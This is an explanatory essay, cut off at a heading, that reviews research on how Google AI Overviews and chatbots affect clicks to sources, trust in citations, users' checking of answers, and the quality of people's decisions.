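The browsing study is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew, a US polling and research organisation, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. Pew then looked at what people did next:

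| Next action | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

On the remaining visits, about two thirds in both cases, people searched Google again or went to some other site.

The true rate of clicks on cited sources may be higher than 1%. Pew's software recorded the addresses people visited but not the results pages they saw, so Pew ran the searches again in April and used the new pages to infer which links had been available. If a source had dropped out of the AI Overview by then, a click on it could have been counted as a visit to another site. This probably happened fairly often, since the links in AI Overviews change so much over time. Pew also collected no more than three sources per AI Overview. However, if a link appeared in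 both the AI Overview and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on it towards the AI Overview, which could have raised the measured rate.

People clicked less on results pages with AI Overviews, but those pages also came from different kinds of searches. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced an AI Overview, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. A year later, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found a similar split among trending searches (64.7% of questions and 9.5% of the rest). The type of search may therefore explain some of the difference in clicks, since someone who types "facebook" will click through whatever else is on the page, while someone who asks how many feet are in a mile may not click either way.

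In a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues tried to account for this with a logistic regression. They adjusted for the length of the query, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. When an AI Overview was present, the odds of a click were about half as high (the model's coefficient was −0.681, and e^−0.681 ≈ 0.51), and the odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high.

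Those figures apply to the simplest queries, because the model lets the difference vary with the wording. Take a ten-word question such as "what happens if you take melatonin every night for years". If the model used plain word counts, its estimates add up to:

−0.681 + 0.123 (question) + 0.124 (noun and verb) + 10 × 0.0194 (length) ≈ −0.24

The odds of a click are then only about 21% lower with an AI Overview. This figure is rough because the question and noun-and-verb adjustments could be due to chance, but it suggests that "half as many clicks" may overstate the drop for longer questions.

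Chapekis and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause. Their model adjusts for how people worded a query, but not for what they wanted. Google objected more strongly, saying that Pew used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

### What happens when the AI Overview is hidden?

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by choosing at random who saw AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. Everyone used Google as their main search engine and installed a Chrome extension on their computer that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

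For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. (It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.) The extension could tell when Google had tried to show an AI Overview, even when it then hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups:

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
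|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that didn't trigger one** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

When AI Overviews appeared, they cut clicks to outside websites by 38%, not counting adverts. Agarwal and Sen revised this figure to 39.8% in June. The click count includes links inside the AI Overview, so clicks on ordinary results alone must have fallen somewhat more. In searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview, the extension had no Overview to hide, and the two groups behaved almost the same. Both groups made about the same number of searches, so people didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

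Nearly all of the effect came from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time. Hiding it there raised clicks per search from 0.32 to 0.60, while hiding one lower down made no difference. But Google decides where to put AI Overviews, so the difference may partly come from the kinds of question that get one at the top. According to PPC Land, the revised paper found a clear effect for informational searches, which would include the melatonin question. It found no clear effect when people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, but there were fewer of those searches.

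In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is roughly 3 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview if "all clicks" covers only pages that had one, and roughly 10 if it covers every results page. Both rates are low, though well above Pew's 1%.

The two studies also differ on how often people click anything. In the experiment, half of the searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview led to at least one click on an outside website, compared with 15% of Pew's visits to pages without one. The participants differed, but Pew also probably missed many clicks because it matched addresses to a later copy of the page. In both studies, though, the share with clicks of either kind was about 40% lower when there was an AI Overview. It was 9% with one and 15% without in Pew's data, and 28% and 46% in the experiment.

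The people who lost their AI Overviews didn't seem to mind. After the two weeks, both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. More than 95% of people in each group either hadn't noticed any change in their search results or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take traffic from publishers "without delivering measurable improvements in user experience".

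That conclusion is fair as long as the emphasis is on "measurable". On Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal said the survey might have missed small gains in convenience because it was given at the end of the two weeks. Someone who saved half a minute on a melatonin question would hardly remember it by then. Satisfaction ratings also don't show whether people got the right answer or what they learned from it.

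PPC Land reports that when AI Overviews were hidden, people were no more likely to go back to the results or leave a page within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the pages. The visits lost to AI Overviews therefore seem to have been about as engaged as the rest. This counts against Google's argument that the clicks people still make after an AI Overview are of higher quality. If that were true, hiding the Overviews should have added many brief, idle visits.

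The experiment shows that many people read the summary instead of the page. But none of this evidence shows that AI Overviews make people less careful. The group without them had no AI answer to check, so its extra clicks came from people who needed to open a page to get their information.

People in the AI Mode group clicked outside links even less often, 0.36 times per conversation compared with 0.52 times per search in the normal group. Their satisfaction was also more than a point lower. But they hadn't chosen AI Mode, and many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so these results are much weaker evidence.

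### Do chatbot users check the answers?

No study of chatbots matches the scale of Pew's click data. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The task gave them a reason to look at the references, but nobody told them to. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

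The researchers take this as a sign that people accept plausible answers without checking them. They may be right, but the paper's main text doesn't specify whether the rates are per link or per answer. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per response on average, so if students clicked 12% of the links, they opened about one source per answer, which is a reasonable amount of checking. Students might also have been able to answer some of the questions themselves, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

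In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported reviewing sources more often than asking a chatbot for a confidence score. Few people may do either often, so this doesn't conflict with low click rates. In interviews for the same study, people said that seeing the relevant passage beside the answer would make checking easier.

Biswas and Lin looked for signs of checking in users' replies to chatbot answers. They collected 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's reply, some from conversations that people had shared publicly and the rest from conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to donate. They used a language model to sort the replies. In 368,644 of the pairs, which they call qualifying pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

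The user visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them. Checking means asking for evidence or confirmation (for example, "are you sure?"), and challenging means disputing the answer or offering a correction. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

Biswas and Lin's 28.7% measures something very different from Pew's 1%, so it is less encouraging than it looks. Someone who reads an answer about melatonin and closes the chat doesn't appear in their data, because there is no reply. A programmer who writes that the suggested code doesn't run counts as challenging the answer, even without having looked at any source. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure only produces another answer from the same system.

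How often users checked or challenged answers also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted information or technical help than when they wanted help with writing.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of answers in the qualifying pairs appealed to authority with language such as "research suggests", while only 1.33% gave readers a written web address to inspect. Software detected the appeals to authority, and when a person checked roughly 20 of the answers it flagged, it had flagged only two thirds of them correctly. Adjusting for this error lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address.

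A more serious problem is that the saved conversations leave out many of the links users saw. Exports from Perplexity and Grok include separate source lists, but those from ChatGPT and Gemini don't. Even Perplexity's exports are incomplete, since 39.8% of the answers whose wording suggested a citation had no link or source in the saved record. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's saved answers contained a written web address, although its models cited at least one page in 89% of the answers that Strauss and colleagues collected. The 1.33% therefore reflects only what the files preserve, and users probably saw links much more often.

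The files also don't record clicks or anything people did outside the chat. A user who looked up melatonin on a health agency's website, found that the answer was right and moved on to another question would count as accepting the answer. The data can't distinguish these users from people who never checked, so the group could be large or tiny.

### When is leaving without a click a good sign?

Search researchers have long used the term "good abandonment" for searches that people leave without clicking because the results page answered their question. This happened before AI summaries, for instance when someone looked up the weather. If most people who leave an AI Overview without clicking have found what they wanted, a low click rate might be a sign that the overview works.

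For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, asked trained judges to watch video recordings of search sessions and decide whether each search had succeeded. The judges rated 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click as successful, compared with 93.5% of the 5,009 searches with one.

These percentages don't apply to searches in general, because the researchers included more of the sessions that are hard to interpret, such as those on phones or with several queries. But they show that you can't tell whether a search succeeded just from whether the user clicked. In one Microsoft experiment, a change to the ranking increased clicks but reduced good abandonment, with no clear improvement overall.

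A search could also count as a success in this study even if the answer was wrong. The judges didn't ask the users anything and relied on visible behavior, such as whether someone stayed on the answer or had to reword the query. Someone who left satisfied with a wrong answer about melatonin would look the same as someone who left satisfied with a right one. Even judging whether the user seemed satisfied is hard to automate. On searches without a click, the researchers' software reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

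In Agarwal and Sen's survey, people who saw AI Overviews were no less satisfied with Google than people who didn't. This is some evidence that people mostly weren't leaving the overviews frustrated.

### What can a click tell us about judgment?

People may open a source for reasons other than checking the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that search engines have usually treated a visit of more than 30 seconds as a sign that a page was useful. After an AI summary, the same visit might mean that the summary left something out, or that it was good enough to make the user curious about a related topic. Someone who opens the health agency's page on melatonin might want to know the right dose and never compare the page with the summary.

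Not clicking is just as hard to interpret. Some people will recognise the agency's name and quickly judge the source good enough without opening it. Others may not care much about the answer, or may not see the sources, since Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone an AI Overview may show none until the user taps "Show more". Pew would count someone who checked a source by lateral reading, as the fact checkers did, as making another Google search, not as clicking a source.

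Clicks were also a poor measure of judgment with ranked lists of search results. In an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people clicked lower-ranked results less often but didn't trust them less. A fall in clicks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have become less sceptical.

Clicks matter more for checking citation support, though. Unless the cited passage appears beside the answer, only readers who open the page could notice that it doesn't support the claim. In Xu and colleagues' audit, about one claim in nine had no support in any page the AI Overview cited. If only a few readers in a hundred open a source, almost everyone who reads such a claim will be unable to tell that it is unsupported. Even those who open a source have to pick the right link and read far enough to see that the claim isn't there.

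## Do people trust supported answers more than unsupported ones?

People trust supported answers only slightly more, unless they see the evidence. In the largest experiment, adding links made people trust AI answers a little more, and replacing one link with a bad one made no measurable difference. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could see search results or were shown sources that contradicted the answer. Even then, they accepted many wrong answers.

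### Higher trust or better judgment?

Suppose people rate their trust in several answers about melatonin from 1 to 7, and researchers then add citations to the answers. These ratings are invented:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without citations | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| With citations | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

The citations raised trust by 0.6 points, but people still trusted the good answers only 0.1 points more than the bad ones, so calibration didn't improve. Average trust alone would make the citations look like a success, even though people also trusted the bad answers more.

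Experiments also differ in what counts as a bad answer. Some keep the text the same and change the links to test whether people notice poor support, while others vary whether the answer is true to test whether they notice errors.

### The same text with different labels and links

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults nine answers each in March and April 2024. The text came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews. Five questions were about disputed policies, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The others were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The researchers then reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings.

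One group saw the text as a plain AI answer with no links. Each of the other groups saw the same text with one change:

| Change from the plain AI answer | Trust (1 to 7) | Willingness to share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as ordinary search, not AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Clickable links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours showing confidence | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Percentage of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
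| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

All of these effects are small. Li and Aral report that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the difference was only 0.043 points. Their main analysis found it statistically significant, probably because it treated the nine ratings from each person as independent. When they randomly reassigned people to groups in 500 simulations, they got a p-value of 0.27, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people were less willing to share AI answers was stronger (p = 0.024).

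The "traditional search" group saw the same text in the style of a featured snippet, the boxed answer that Google sometimes puts above its results. Neither group saw a ranked list, so the experiment compares two labels for one piece of text and can't show whether people trust an answer engine less than a page of links.

The effect of links on trust did hold up in the simulations (p = 0.030). To test whether link quality mattered, the researchers made second versions of seven answers, replacing one link in each with a broken link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). Each person in the links group saw three answers with a bad link. Trust in these answers was 0.021 points lower, with a margin of error of roughly 0.03 either way. There is no clear sign that people noticed the bad links, but a bad link could have cancelled up to about half of the 0.09-point gain. The estimate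 for irrelevant links alone is too imprecise to be useful.

Participants could open the links, but few seem to have done so. People who had links made 0.33 more clicks per answer than people who didn't, counting every click on the page. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, people opened only about one link for every three answers, and the altered answers also contained valid links. Most participants therefore probably never opened a bad link. The result shows that people trust links they haven't opened, but not that they would ignore a bad link after opening it. It also doesn't show what happens when all of an answer's links are bad.

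One of Google's original answers was a better test of whether links raise trust in a wrong answer. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, the AI Overview included higher government spending and tax cuts, which fight deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Adding links still raised trust in this answer. Links had a clear effect on only three of the nine topics, so this one result suggests that links can raise trust in a wrong answer, but not that they generally do.

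### Did showing the model's confidence lower trust?

In the group that saw colours, green marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content online. Orange marked statements for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Participants saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange, and they trusted the orange-only answers 0.338 points less. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but no participant saw an answer with only green.

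If people saw the two versions about equally often, we can estimate the effect of each compared with no highlighting:

orange only ≈ −0.157 − (0.338 ÷ 2) ≈ −0.33

both colours ≈ −0.157 + (0.338 ÷ 2) ≈ +0.01

The paper says that both versions lowered trust, but nearly all of the loss must have come from the orange-only version. The researchers used orange to warn people about claims for which they had found conflicting evidence, so lower trust may have been the right response. They collected ratings only for whole answers, so we can't tell whether people doubted the orange sentences in particular.

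Made-up ratings also affected people's trust. Some answers included a line saying what percentage of users had found the information helpful, but the researchers had picked the percentage at random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. This difference was ten times as large as the effect of a bad link, probably because everyone could see the percentage.

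### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ten questions of their own, which is closer to real searching. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, shown as small numbers. For valid citations, the researchers searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the top results. For random citations, they attached pages found for other people's questions, so an answer about melatonin might cite a page about the Moon.

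Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, valid citations raised trust by an estimated 0.394 points compared with none. Answers with random citations scored an estimated 0.268 points lower than those with valid ones, so random citations still raised trust by about 0.13 points.

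Ding and colleagues say that trust increased even when the citations were random, but the increase was 0.13 points, which is weak evidence. The spread of the ratings suggests a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the published code treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to interpret. Participants could see a citation's address only by moving the mouse over its number, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the rest, they had no direct way to tell the two kinds apart. The checked answers don't seem to explain the whole gap. To do so, random citations would have had to lower trust in those answers by about 2.7 points (0.268 ÷ 0.098), but checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations.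 People who checked a random citation didn't trust later answers less, either. Each person saw only one kind of citation, so the groups may have differed by chance.

### Does checking make people trust less?

People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Someone who already doubts an answer about melatonin is more likely to look at its source, and would probably have given it a low rating anyway. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, based on a theory that people monitor others less when they trust them. Some checks may also have been accidental, since it is easier to move the mouse over a citation by mistake when there are five than when there is one. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% moved the mouse over at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw a single citation.

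In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people using Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but people didn't feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot, which would make them less likely to catch an error in those sources.

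To learn how checking affects trust, researchers have to randomly assign who checks. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 560 people in *Catch Me if You Search*. Each person rated the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were true, three had a minor error and three had a major one. For example, one answer with a minor error said that swallowed gum can often block the intestines.

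A control group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a screenshot of Google's top three results for each question. A third group had to search Google, using a query that the researchers supplied but participants could change, and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | True | Minor error | Major error | Gap, true and minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
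| Screenshot of results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

In this experiment, people who had to search were clearly better calibrated, rating true answers higher and false ones lower. Checking therefore doesn't always make people more suspicious. The effect depends on what they find, and about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. However, the participants searched for themselves instead of opening a citation, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of links in an answer.

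The screenshot provided most of the improvement without requiring any searching. But it lowered ratings of false answers without raising ratings of true ones. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system presents evidence for its own answer. Even with search results, people rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale on average, so they probably missed many of these errors.

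Companies may have little reason to add such a feature, because it could make their product less popular even if it makes users better judges. Participants who had search results rated the AI lower overall (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the control group), perhaps because they noticed more of its mistakes or because checking took effort.

### Can sources help people reject wrong answers?

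Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers measured how often people's final answer agreed with Theta's:

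| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The negative gaps mean that people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. One asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

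Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links widened the gap between the two. The last row most resembles an answer engine, which gives both reasons and links. Adding links to an explanation widened the gap by 7.6 percentage points, but people still agreed with 77% of the wrong answers.

Participants also rated how well Theta justified each answer, from 1 to 7. With an explanation but no links, right and wrong answers scored almost the same (5.52 and 5.51). Adding links raised the score for right answers to 5.99 and slightly lowered the score for wrong ones to 5.44, so the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.55. In the invented ratings at the start of this section, by contrast, citations raised both scores equally.

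People opened at least one link in 26% of the tasks that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were still wrong most of the time, but they got the question right more often than those who didn't (37.0% compared with 24.2%). People chose whether to check, as in the study by Ding and colleagues, so some of that difference may be because more careful people opened links.

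The links in this experiment were also unusually helpful because they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, where readers could discover that an answer was wrong. In an answer engine, the error may come from the cited page, in which case opening the link would only seem to confirm it.

### Contradictions and "I'm not sure"

Sometimes an answer contains a clue that it is wrong. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil put more than two thirds of South Americans there, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. But the contradictions occurred naturally and affected only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain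 part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for readers.

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 workshop paper, Sohn, Hong and Park tested how a model's stated uncertainty affects people's use of citations. Some answers to trivia questions began with "I'm not sure", and every answer had a citation that either matched it or led to an unrelated page. People opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of those that didn't. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of the answers with matching citations and 16% of those with unrelated ones.

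These differences look large, but the study had only six participants. Across all the answers, whether or not people opened the source, the results are much less impressive:

| Share of answers accepted | Matching citation | Unrelated citation | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 63.3% | 60.0% | 3.3 |
| "I'm not sure" | 56.7% | 50.0% | 6.7 |

Each percentage is based on 60 answers, so the gaps amount to two answers in the first row and four in the second. The figures also imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted nearly all of the answers with unrelated citations but only about 62% of those with matching ones. This is odd, because they couldn't have known which citations matched. The small sample may explain it, or the figures may contain a mistake.

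The tables also don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Half of the answers were correct, so someone who rejected an answer because its citation was unrelated may have rejected a correct one. Sohn and colleagues call the study a pilot, and it is best treated as a reason to run a larger study.

### Passages work better than AI explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

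The paper's text doesn't give the share of wrong answers that each group accepted, but we can estimate it from the averages:

wrong answers accepted ≈ (0.30 + share of all answers accepted − share judged correctly) ÷ 0.60

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
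| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People with AI explanations accepted almost all of the right answers but missed far more errors, so overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. The explanations therefore raised trust but made it less well calibrated. People with the paragraphs took less time than people with the full article and missed no more errors, although those with the full article may have been slightly more accurate on answers that summarised or listed several points.

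The experiment's design put AI explanations at some disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. It still pointed out the error in some wrong answers. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have done better. But answer engines also usually give text that supports their own conclusions, so the result is a reason to show readers the relevant passage as well as a link.

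*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) also found that visible evidence helped people judge claims. It tested a data-analysis chatbot whose citations opened a small window showing the steps behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Showing code instead did less to make incorrect claims seem inaccurate, perhaps because the code was harder to follow.

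In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which responses based on retrieved sources were more trustworthy, and tested how different explanations affected their choices. People's judgments didn't always match the quality of the responses.

### Would this happen in people's own searches?

Unopened links probably also raise trust in everyday searches, because people can see that an answer has links without clicking them. Ding and colleagues found this effect when people asked their own questions, and Li and Aral found it when the researchers chose the questions. The size of the effect is much less certain. Many people already had opinions about gun control or immigration, which may have left less room for links to change their ratings. Both studies also used answers from early 2024. People now see cited AI answers often, which may lead them to pay less attention to the links,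 or more.

The improvements in calibration are less likely to carry over when they depend on people choosing to check sources. People checked much more in some settings than in others. Participants clicked on sources 26% of the time in the online experiment, but 64% of the time in a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud on a video call. In everyday Google searches, very few people open the sources in an AI Overview.

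In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, requiring people to search widened the gap between true answers and those with minor errors by 0.42 points. If only one person in ten chose to search, and the others gained nothing, the average improvement would be roughly 0.04 points. It could be larger if the people who choose to search are good at it, or smaller if they mostly search when they already know the topic.

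The experiments also made people more alert than they usually are. Participants had to rate each answer's accuracy or decide whether to accept it, which reminded them that it might be wrong. In the three larger experiments on spotting errors, between 30% and 67% of the answers were wrong. Someone whose answer engine got the last 20 questions right has less reason to be on guard when it makes a mistake about melatonin.

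But people may care more about their own questions than about a researcher's. Someone deciding whether to take melatonin every night has more reason to read the evidence than someone paid a few dollars to answer questions about Brazil. People asking their own questions may also know enough to notice a mistake, whereas Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that few people could answer. None of these experiments measured whether people with a real decision to make were better at telling good answers from bad ones.

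The features most likely to help in everyday use show evidence, such as search results or a relevant passage, beside the answer. People still have to read the evidence, but they don't have to open a link. A passage can mislead if the system picks a sentence that agrees with its answer and leaves out the next sentence's caveat that the evidence is limited.

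## Do people learn and decide worse than with a list of links?

The effect of AI answers depends mostly on whether they are right. People given correct answers decide about as well as people with a list of links, and usually faster, but those given wrong answers do much worse because many of them accept what the AI says. People also seem to learn less deeply from an AI summary than from reading several pages, even when the facts are the same. The evidence on breadth of reading is more favourable to AI answers, which showed readers a wider range of topics in a large newspaper experiment.

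Averaging people's accuracy over the tool's right and wrong answers can therefore mislead. Suppose people using an AI tool answer 95% of questions correctly when the tool is right and 20% when it is wrong. They would score about 91% if the tool erred on one question in 20, and about 58% if it erred on half, even though they relied on it equally in both cases.

### Choosing between two cars

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked 90 people in the United States, recruited in spring 2023, which of two SUVs was better for deliveries. The right answer was always the SUV with more cargo space for its length. Each person used either a search engine built on Bing or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI tool answered from the model's memory and gave no links.

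Every participant compared five pairs of cars. The AI was usually right about the first four. The researchers chose the fifth because the AI tended to get one car's cargo space wrong, giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
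| Right choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The small difference on the first four pairs could easily be due to chance. On the fifth, all 27 people who got a wrong answer from the AI chose the wrong car, and all 24 who got a right answer chose the right one. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again. Many of the successful users had asked in a way that the AI handled better, so they weren't necessarily more sceptical. Most of those who failed had pasted in the whole question, while all 11 people who used four or more queries got accurate answers. The people with the AI tool rated it about as reliable as the other group rated theirs, so they seem not to have noticed its mistake.

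The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* describes an early, very small study in which people checking a news story scored 5.83 with ChatGPT and 8.37 with Google. Here too, whether ChatGPT got the story right depended on how people worded the question.

The search engine had one advantage in the car experiment, because its results often led to ready-made pages comparing the two cars. A list of links might help less with a question like the one about nightly melatonin, because one page may not be enough to settle it.

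### Marking the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check the model's answers. They had 120 people compare three pairs of cars using GPT-3, an older model that outputs a probability for each number it writes. Some people saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red. Others saw those in red and the rest in green.

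On the third pair, where the AI's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The warnings worked mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people who saw colours and began by asking for the full comparison, 24 people made 5 useful follow-up queries on the second pair, where the AI was right, and 31 people made 15 on the third.

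This is better evidence for warnings than Li and Aral's experiment with colours, which measured trust but not decisions. But the researchers made the warnings unusually reliable. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so the red marks tended to fall on real errors, and anyone who asked again could get the right answer. Ordinary users can't count on either. Even with both advantages, more than 40% of participants who saw the warnings chose the wrong car.

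### What happens with newer systems?

The AI tools in those experiments had no access to the web, so their users had no sources to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that searched the web and gave working links. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. People could click a button to see Google results, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

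Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited. So people who want to check an answer may mostly run their own search.

For each standard deviation of extra trust in chatbots, people's odds of answering correctly were about 72% higher when the chatbot was right (e^0.54 ≈ 1.72) and about 31% lower when it was wrong (e^−0.37 ≈ 0.69). When the researchers combined all the answers, these effects cancelled out, so trust appeared to make no difference.

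When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high if it used emojis and a friendly tone. The evidence for this is only moderately strong (p = 0.030), and the friendly tone had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

People who visited more non-AI websites didn't do better, while people who consulted other AI tools did slightly better. This doesn't show that web searches are useless for checking, because people chose whether to check. The researchers also picked questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone who looked it up could easily find the same mistake. The experiment also had no group that saw only a list of links.

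Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, did include such a group. They gave 261 people one of three medical questions, including whether melatonin helps with jet lag (it does, according to a Cochrane review, a systematic review of medical trials). One group saw ten ordinary links. A second also saw an AI overview written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. To detect over-reliance, the researchers had told the model to give the wrong answer if someone asked the medical question directly, so people who depended only on the overview would be more likely to answer wrongly.

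A third group had the incorrect overview and a chatbot that taught lateral reading without answering the question. The chatbot didn't significantly improve people's answers or make them explore more results, largely because they spent time talking to it instead of searching. People engaged with the advice, but many wanted a quicker answer.

### When AI answers do no harm

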